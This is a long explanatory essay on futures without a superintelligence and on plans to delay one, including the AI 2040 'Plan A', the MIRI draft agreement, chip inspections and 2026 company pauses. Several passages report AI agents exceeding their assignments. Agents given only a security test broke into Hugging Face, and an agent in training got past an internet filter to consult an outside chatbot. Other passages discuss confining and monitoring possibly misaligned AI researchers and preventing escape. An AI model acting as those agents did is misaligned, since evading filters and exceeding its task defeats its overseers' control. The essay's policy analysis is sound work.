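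Surveys of AI use support the argument. Narayanan's slides report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people were about a quarter more productive while using AI, but used it too little to raise overall productivity much. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

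Medicine gives another reason for caution. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that the explanation is some identifiable skill that AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. American doctors have adopted AI mostly for mundane work such as transcribing notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

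Some of this evidence is already out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. It then grew to about 800 million by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. User counts are weak evidence of what people do with a product, but Anthropic's experience is harder to dismiss. AI took over most of the company's coding in less than a year and a half, which changed how the entire organisation works. However, software is unusually easy to check, and the firm that made the AI was especially well placed to adopt it.

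Poor reliability could still hold back everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a paper in which they ask developers to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten is accurate by most standards, but few companies would let it book without supervision.

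The most important objection is that an intelligence explosion would happen inside AI companies, which adopt their own inventions at once, so it would not need to wait for hospitals or law firms. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but in September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this. Within a year, Anthropic was reporting that AI did about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. This makes "nowhere close" difficult to defend, though it doesn't refute their argument, because self-improvement may not yet sustain itself.

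Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI would have much room to surpass people. More computation brings a decisive advantage in chess, but they think it doesn't in most tasks. The accuracy of an election forecast, for example, depends on polls and on chance, so a trained team with simple tools may already be nearly as accurate as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such teams at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use. That is true, but if AI is one of those tools, the comparison no longer shows how much the people contribute.

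The argument that AI will spread slowly is stronger for the economy than for security. A bank that wants to use AI has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal doesn't. Slow diffusion could therefore delay the benefits more than the attacks. Narayanan proposes strengthening the free press, fair labour markets and other institutions that help society withstand shocks. He thinks attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted developers would make the shocks more sudden when they came.

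It is unclear whether all this describes a world without a singularity. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that "normal" is the wrong word, because the essay seems to lead, over a few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on its definition, but they don't claim that progress will stop. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for factories but not for computers. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from 2026, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that has no bearing on whether the view is correct.

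### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a future in which AI improves itself quickly but never becomes a single powerful mind. He calls it comprehensive AI services. People already use AI for services such as translation and image recognition. Developing a new service is also a set of tasks, including working out what the customer wants, designing a system, testing it and fixing it after complaints. As AI takes over more of these tasks, services help to build better services, and eventually they cover almost everything people want done.

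Progress could be very fast in a world without a singularity. Drexler expects automated research to produce better algorithms and training methods with little human guidance, and he sees this as the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, progress doesn't level off, and no program has to rewrite itself. The improvement is spread across the whole industry, as it is when engineers use one generation of computers to design the next. People still guide the applications, because a product is worth little if it doesn't do what its users want.

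Drexler gives the example of a superhuman translator, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry but would use it only to turn one text into another. Once it had finished, it would have no other goal and no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. He also expects people to keep making strategic decisions themselves. On a battlefield, the need for speed may force commanders to hand control to AI, but a government choosing its long-term policy has time to ask for advice and consider it.

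Drexler's world is better described as a different kind of singularity than as the absence of one. It might not meet Vinge's definition, because nobody in it has created a creature that surpasses humans. But if its AI services together outperform the best people at almost every intellectual task, they are collectively a form of superintelligence, and events could be just as hard to foresee.

This world would also be dangerous. Drexler warns that bad actors could use the services, that companies could make them addictive, and that someone could use them to build the agents he considers unnecessary. He thinks there would be little incentive to do so, since the services could already provide whatever people wanted.

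So far, developers have partly followed his path. AI has taken over AI research task by task, much as he described, but companies have also found it profitable to sell general models that translate, write code and act on a user's behalf for hours. AI systems given narrow tasks have not always stayed within them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were assigned only to complete a security test but went far beyond it.

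### Growth with fewer people

If AI never takes over research, progress over the coming centuries will depend on how many people there are to come up with ideas. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, which underlies Ord's growth equation, growth slows as ideas get harder to find, unless the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number grows by n per cent a year, progress settles at λn/β per cent a year, where λ again allows for duplicated effort and β for the rising difficulty of new ideas. With a constant population, progress keeps slowing but never quite stops.

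Jones asked what happens if the population falls in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). The question is not far-fetched. Women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and the United Nations' 2024 projections show world population peaking in the 2080s. If the number of researchers falls by a fraction η each year, technology approaches a ceiling. As a multiple of today's level, the ceiling is

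(1 + β × g / (λ × η))^(1/β)

where g is the present growth rate. Take a growth rate of 2 per cent, a λ of 1 and a β of 3, and suppose that incomes rise in step with technology and researchers remain a fixed share of the population. Starting from eight billion people, the results are:

| World population | Income after 100 years | Income after 1,000 years | Population after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
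| Constant | 1.9 times today's | 3.9 times | 8 billion |
| Falling 0.5 per cent a year | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | about 50 million |
| Falling 1 per cent a year | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | about 350,000 |

For the first century the difference is slight, which would make the problem easy to ignore. After that, incomes in the bottom row almost stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet". Even if ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), technology still levels off at about 7.4 times its present level when the population falls by 1 per cent a year, because eventually hardly anyone is left to improve it.

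Vinge's Golden Age avoids this because its population settles at three billion. On the same assumptions, if the population took about two centuries to fall that far, incomes would double in that time but reach only about three times today's level a thousand years later. People might be content with that, but growth would be extremely slow by the standards of the past two centuries.

One objection is that populations may not keep falling. Suppose 1 per cent of people belong to groups that grow by 2 per cent a year while everyone else declines by 1 per cent. The growing groups would become the majority after about 150 years if their children had equally large families. In the past, many children of large families have had smaller families themselves.

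Longer lives would help too. If women had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the one before. But if nobody died, the generations would accumulate, and the population would rise towards four times the size of the first generation. Accidental deaths would eventually undo this growth, but Vinge's case for research into ageing is still stronger in a world with few children than he suggested.

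Societies could also train more researchers, since only a small share of people do research now. Ten times as many researchers would raise the ceiling in the bottom row from 1.9 times today's income to about 3.9 times. This substantial gain can happen only once, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%.

The strongest objection is that researchers don't have to be human. Even the AI in Slow Burn contributes to new drugs and materials. If companies kept adding computers that could do research, the effective number of researchers would grow even as the number of people fell, and the ceiling would disappear. If some essential part of research still needed people, there would still be a ceiling, but a higher one. Permanent stagnation therefore requires both that the population keeps falling and that AI never becomes good enough at research to make up for it.

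### Life in these worlds

Predictions about everyday life deserve less trust than predictions about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the next few years of AI's technical progress with surprising accuracy but was mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later conceded. Few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions.

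In the Age of Failed Dreams, life would be familiar. People would watch better films, and human controllers would still guide flights. A world in which AI levelled off near its present abilities would feel stranger. In A Bright Winter, doctors learn to check AI's diagnoses, and tens of millions of people use coding assistants and digital companions. In Slow Burn, many young people rely on these companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and become less willing to make the effort that human relationships require. False videos of major events are so common that voters trust very little of what they see.

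Most office workers would still have jobs in these worlds, but their work would be different. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* that people will spend more and more of their working time directing and controlling AI. The Government Office for Science expects much the same by 2030, with employees supervising several agents and concentrating on judgement. This could create a shortage of good judgement later, because people usually acquire it by doing routine work when they are young, and routine jobs disappear first in both of the Office's slow scenarios. In Drexler's world, people might do little more than choose among proposals, and it is unclear who would pay them for that.

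Where employers and governments still needed people, citizens would keep much of the political influence that gradual disempowerment would take from them. AI would still cause political disputes. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against it. In Open Frontier, most countries outside the United States and Europe depend on Chinese systems, which gives China influence over them, and Western regulators can do little about the harm those systems cause. Narayanan thinks people should worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence, and fears that defences against superintelligence would give companies and governments too much power.

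The greatest difference would be in planning. Vinge thought that without a singularity, plans for more than fifty years ahead could be very important. Someone who is 25 in 2026 will turn 70 in 2071, and without a singularity they will need a pension, a habitable coast and enough younger people to look after them. If the Golden Age were coming, governments could try out different population sizes and lifespans over centuries and learn from the results. If the Wheel of Time were more likely, they would do better to store seeds, tools and instructions where survivors could find them, and to make the instructions readable without a computer.

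Because a long pause would look much like a permanent halt, a careful government would keep paying people to watch for the idea that might restart progress. But it would find the expense harder to justify to voters with each year that no such idea appeared.

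## What would it take to hold the singularity off on purpose?

A deliberate halt would have to be enforced, unlike a natural plateau in AI progress, because superintelligence would still be possible and whoever built it in secret might gain enormous power. Governments would have to find the chips that could train it, monitor how their owners use them, and stop anyone who cheats. They would also have to agree on when to lift the halt.

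### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An early proposal, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity until It's Better Understood?* (2012), was to delay the singularity with an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, but not vastly so. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a large number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel thought the idea deserved serious consideration but wasn't sure it was wise.

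The main trouble is that the nanny's builders would first have to solve much of the problem that the delay is meant to give people time to solve. Nobody can yet give an AI a goal, such as the inhibition against rapid self-improvement, and be confident that it will keep it. If the builders made a mistake, a flawed AI would already control the robots, and even if they succeeded, they would have written the rules for everyone else. The rule about majorities would also do little to protect a minority that the majority was happy to see mistreated.

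### Plan A

More recent proposals leave enforcement to governments, at least at first. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, reduced the plan to four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Governments would gain time by forbidding intelligence explosions. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries would catch up with the leaders, so that no small group has all the power. The parties would also have to be able to undo their progress, because otherwise the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much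 computing power if the deal collapsed.

In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. They also track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Under the plan, companies train more capable models in the early 2030s, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and set billions of copies to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

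These AI researchers might not be trustworthy either, so the plan is to confine them. Network connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search visitors for USB drives. AI from rival companies would monitor the researchers and report anything suspicious to people. Human scientists would also create some misaligned AIs on purpose, under strict controls, to find out what they could do.

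Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, people give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of destroying the world. Presidents and parliaments still decide everyday policy. This is fairly close to Goertzel's nanny, except that researchers would have years to test it before it took charge. In the story, superintelligence follows soon after, but Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advise it.

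The economy would still grow fast during the delay. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in the story is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and governments use tradable permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year. World output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of roughly 70 per cent a year. Only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and a "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages. Alexander says the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The dividend therefore grows 64-fold in two years, while the capped economy could grow no more than fourfold. Unless the price adjustment explains the difference, the share of output that goes to the dividend would have to rise at least sixteenfold.

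Kokotajlo expects people in this world to live in new, robot-built homes and to feel far wealthier. He is less sure about their social lives. He thinks today's political factions would break up and new ones would fight over questions that hardly anyone asks now. People would still think at their ordinary speed, so society would change much more slowly than technology, but fast enough to be bewildering.

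### The case against a full pause

The AI Futures Project also considered shutting down advanced AI development, which it calls Plan S. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the group is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for.

Alexander gives more detailed reasons for not going too slowly. One is that treaties break down. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving for ten years, but only a 21 per cent chance of surviving for thirty.

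Some chips would also stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If progress depended only on chips, work that took a country one year with all its chips would take 67 years with 1.5 per cent of them. The secret project would go faster than that because the plan's openness would let it read everyone else's published research.

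Better chips and methods would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment that a university could afford, which inspectors would struggle to find. The background risk of nuclear war and pandemics would also continue throughout a delay. Alexander thinks this background risk would allow a slightly longer wait than the other considerations, but still decades rather than centuries.

Kokotajlo supports Plan A because he considers every alternative worse. The forecasters give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and he cites about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

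### The MIRI draft agreement

The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, accepts much less risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They propose holding AI at roughly its present level, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing systems.

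The United States and China would again lead the coalition, as the first members of an executive council. The draft covers the whole world because an American pause without China might gain only about six months, and a US-China agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain only a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

Its central rule limits the computing used to train a model. Training runs of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so training it again would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run would produce something dangerous.

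Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At around 10^15 useful operations a second for each chip, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so a small group could train a modest model in private. The group would need about two years to reach the upper threshold and break the main rule.

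The coalition would also ban research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and list other drawbacks of their plan. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money.

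For everyone except AI researchers, everyday life under this agreement might resemble life in a world where AI levels off on its own. Governments would interview researchers about their work and encourage colleagues to report any who broke the rules.

The two plans differ most over whether AI can help solve alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of human research alone would probably not be enough, but that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AIs may be unable to solve the problem, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. Either the AIs would already have to be aligned, or people would have to get honest work out of unaligned ones.

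Confinement could stop an AI from escaping, but it couldn't show that the AI's research is right. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people and AIs working together to agree on wrong answers, when the right one is probably to stop using modern methods altogether. He still thinks Plan A has some chance of producing evidence that would persuade leaders to shut development down. A mathematical proof that others could check would help, and Alexander hopes for a new, still hypothetical kind of AI that people can prove things about.

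### Inspectors and cheats

Neither plan requires governments to trust each other. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the other watches. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars, and monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet, though Alexander thinks it could be ready in one or two years.

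Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. They would have to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites by tracing sales, watching power consumption and talking to informants. Scher and colleagues think the ban on research is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That may be optimistic, because researchers can share ideas in private conversations, which are harder to monitor than chips.

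If a country cheats, the draft calls for diplomacy and economic sanctions first and leaves room for other means of disrupting its work. Those would presumably include sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The draft would also allow such measures against countries that never signed, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone.

Plan A proposes a threat it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side builds its new data centres where the other could easily reach them, for example China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since it began, so neither could race much faster than it could before the deal.

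*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that such exposed buildings would be valuable hostages. In a crisis, each government might attack first, or destroy everything because of a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence works partly because some weapons would survive a first strike, but these data centres would not survive one. Canada and Mongolia might also refuse to host them.

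*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, adds that nothing can detect a dangerous AI the way radar detects a missile launch, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree. A country that relied less on computing than its rival might gain by destroying both sides' data centres.

The essay's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout at each other on the phone until China gives way. A treaty normally narrows what the parties can fight about, and governments might hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy under a treaty that doesn't do this.

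One of the plan's authors answered that nations could muddle through case by case, and that this would still be better than an open race. He invited critics to suggest a better institution. This is a reasonable defence of trying, but it doesn't remove the obstacle to signing, which is that China would reject any voting rule that gave the United States a majority, and vice versa.

China may not want the deal. Plan A assumes that China will fear falling further behind, but the essay puts the American lead in AI at only about eight months and points out that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. The plan's author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. But neither side would have much reason to want one if each believed it was about to win.

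### Better algorithms

A limit on training runs weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. The upper threshold, above which runs are illegal, is a hundred times the lower one, below which they need no approval. At the estimated rate, a model that only an illegal run could produce today could be trained without approval in a little over four years.

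| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until one-hundredth is enough |
|---|---|
| 6.3-fold | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 1.3-fold | about 18 years |
| 1.1-fold | about 48 years |

The first row uses the rate Chan and colleagues start from, a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months. The rates in the last two rows are invented, but they show what a research ban would have to achieve for the agreement to last decades. Without such a ban, governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

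Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start, in which case limits on chips would achieve little.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their research. It argues that a company has less incentive to look for better algorithms if it can't keep them to itself. It also aims for most improvement to come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. The plan needs to last only about ten years, so it can tolerate more leakage than a thirty-year agreement. But the openness is hard to reverse, because published methods would remain known even if governments destroyed data centres after the deal collapsed.

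Some of the MIRI draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before AI could do a substantial part of AI development, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. They wrote this in November 2025, before AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development largely by itself. An agreement signed now would probably need the more invasive controls they had hoped to avoid.

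### The danger of authoritarian control

Plan A would let inspectors read much of what passes through the world's AI systems. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer. The plan protects some private use by forbidding companies to store what customers write. But it allows only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to run with full protection, while 100 million could run with partial protection and 100 billion with none. At those limits, about one-millionth of the world's computing would be fully private. A government that read the rest would know nearly everything about people who used AI for business, politics and personal advice.

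The plan's author replied that Plan A would still work with much more private computing. He also argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government won the race, because Plan A at least gives the public and several countries access to advanced AI. He acknowledged that governments could sign a version with privacy protections and later remove them.

A commenter on the essay thinks the people carrying out a plan to spread power would keep it for themselves from the start, because every such plan has a similar version that lets them do so, and they would always prefer that version. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since governments have often accepted courts and constitutions that limit them. But they usually did so because citizens had some way to force them, and Plan A would leave nine out of ten Americans without jobs, so they could not strike.

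Scher and colleagues also defend their draft by arguing that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, so many of the powers the draft requires are not new. Their warning about concentrated power conflicts with their belief that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey, because people can't rule through an AI that disobeys or kills them. The warning is stronger for AI just short of superintelligence, which may be obedient enough to serve a ruler.

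To someone who expects no superintelligence soon, either plan would bring surveillance and lost research without any benefit. Mowshowitz wants people to take Plan A seriously, but he agrees that anyone with that view should oppose it.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement said the American government might instead take over the AI companies. A president who believed superintelligence was near would have little reason to leave it in private hands, and taking over unpopular companies might be easier to explain to voters than a treaty with China. A takeover would put the most advanced AI under one government's control, which Plan A is supposed to prevent.

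### Medicine and wealth

At the present rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year halt, and better AI might have saved some of them. On a person-affecting view, this is the most serious objection to the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues would still allow narrow AI, which could include drug-discovery tools, so we would lose only the medicine that depends on more general AI. If they are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, launching it early would not save any of these people.

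People could also get much more out of the AI they already have. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at today's level would transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did. Semafor expects present systems to support years of innovation once companies have built enough data centres, although it calls the politics of Plan A "a bit like a fairy tale".

Plan A loses far less, at least on its own forecasts. Alexander suggests it could bring a cure for cancer by 2035, because AIs as good as the best human scientists would work throughout the pause, though trials on patients would still take time. The policy writer Séb Krier, whose criticism appears in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, thinks the forecasters get much of the economics wrong. He doubts that AI will spread so quickly or bring explosive growth so soon. He also doubts that governments could force companies to share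 their inventions without greatly reducing the profits that are supposed to pay for everything.

The forecasters answer that their plan gives outsiders plenty of evidence and room to experiment, so people could correct mistakes. Mowshowitz also thinks the growth figures are too optimistic but that the plan would survive without them. The inspections and the ceiling on capability probably would survive slower growth, but the dividend would be far smaller than in the story, and voters who had lost their jobs might stop supporting the deal.

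### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Both plans are supposed to end in superintelligence, but neither guarantees it. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. The MIRI draft would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. It suggests that reaching that point might require researchers with a record of solving alignment problems over many years, a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might also insist on solving unemployment and the concentration of power first.

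Each added condition makes the wait longer. If a single condition has a 10 per cent chance of being met each year, there is an even chance of meeting it within about seven years. With four such conditions, independent of each other, it takes more than seventeen years to reach an even chance of having met them all. Some conditions may also make others harder to meet, since scientists can't easily build a record of aligning advanced AI while it is illegal to make AI more advanced.

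Politics could also prolong the halt. The United States and China would probably both have to agree to lift it, and whichever expected to do worse in the new race would have a reason to refuse. Inspectors' careers would depend on the restrictions. After thirty years, most voters would hardly remember a time when AI was improving, and resuming development would mean accepting a risk of extinction for an uncertain benefit.

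If humanity never developed superintelligence as a result, the loss might be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. But each new generation could reverse the decision, while nobody could reverse extinction. It is also hard to believe both that the agreement will soon collapse and that it will last forever. Even with a 2 per cent chance of collapse each year, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century.

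A false suspicion would also be enough to end an agreement and restart the race. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

### Restraint in 2026

AI companies have paused some of their work this year, usually after something went wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the company stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, says the company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

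In late September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, OpenAI went further and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

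These pauses show that a company can stop voluntarily even when billions of dollars are at stake. But the company decides when to stop and when to continue, and competitors don't have to join in. Promises to pause have not been reliable either. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

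In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its speed, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators could tell the public whether a company was keeping its word, but they could not slow it down unless someone gave them that power.

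Chan and colleagues suggest ways governments could supply that power. They could require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. They could make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Regulators might be able to pause particular research jobs in a data centre without switching off the services customers use. Some experiments might have to run on computers with no outside connection.

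These measures are closer to speed limits than to a ban, and a government could introduce them one at a time. Kokotajlo proposes another, which would make companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the American developers would slow both. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such rules, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

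American policy has not gone that far. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

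The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. On 25 September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel might prevent a misunderstanding during the next escape or break-in. Neither government would learn from it where the other's chips are, which is the first step in both Plan A and the MIRI draft. The next exchange is due by November.
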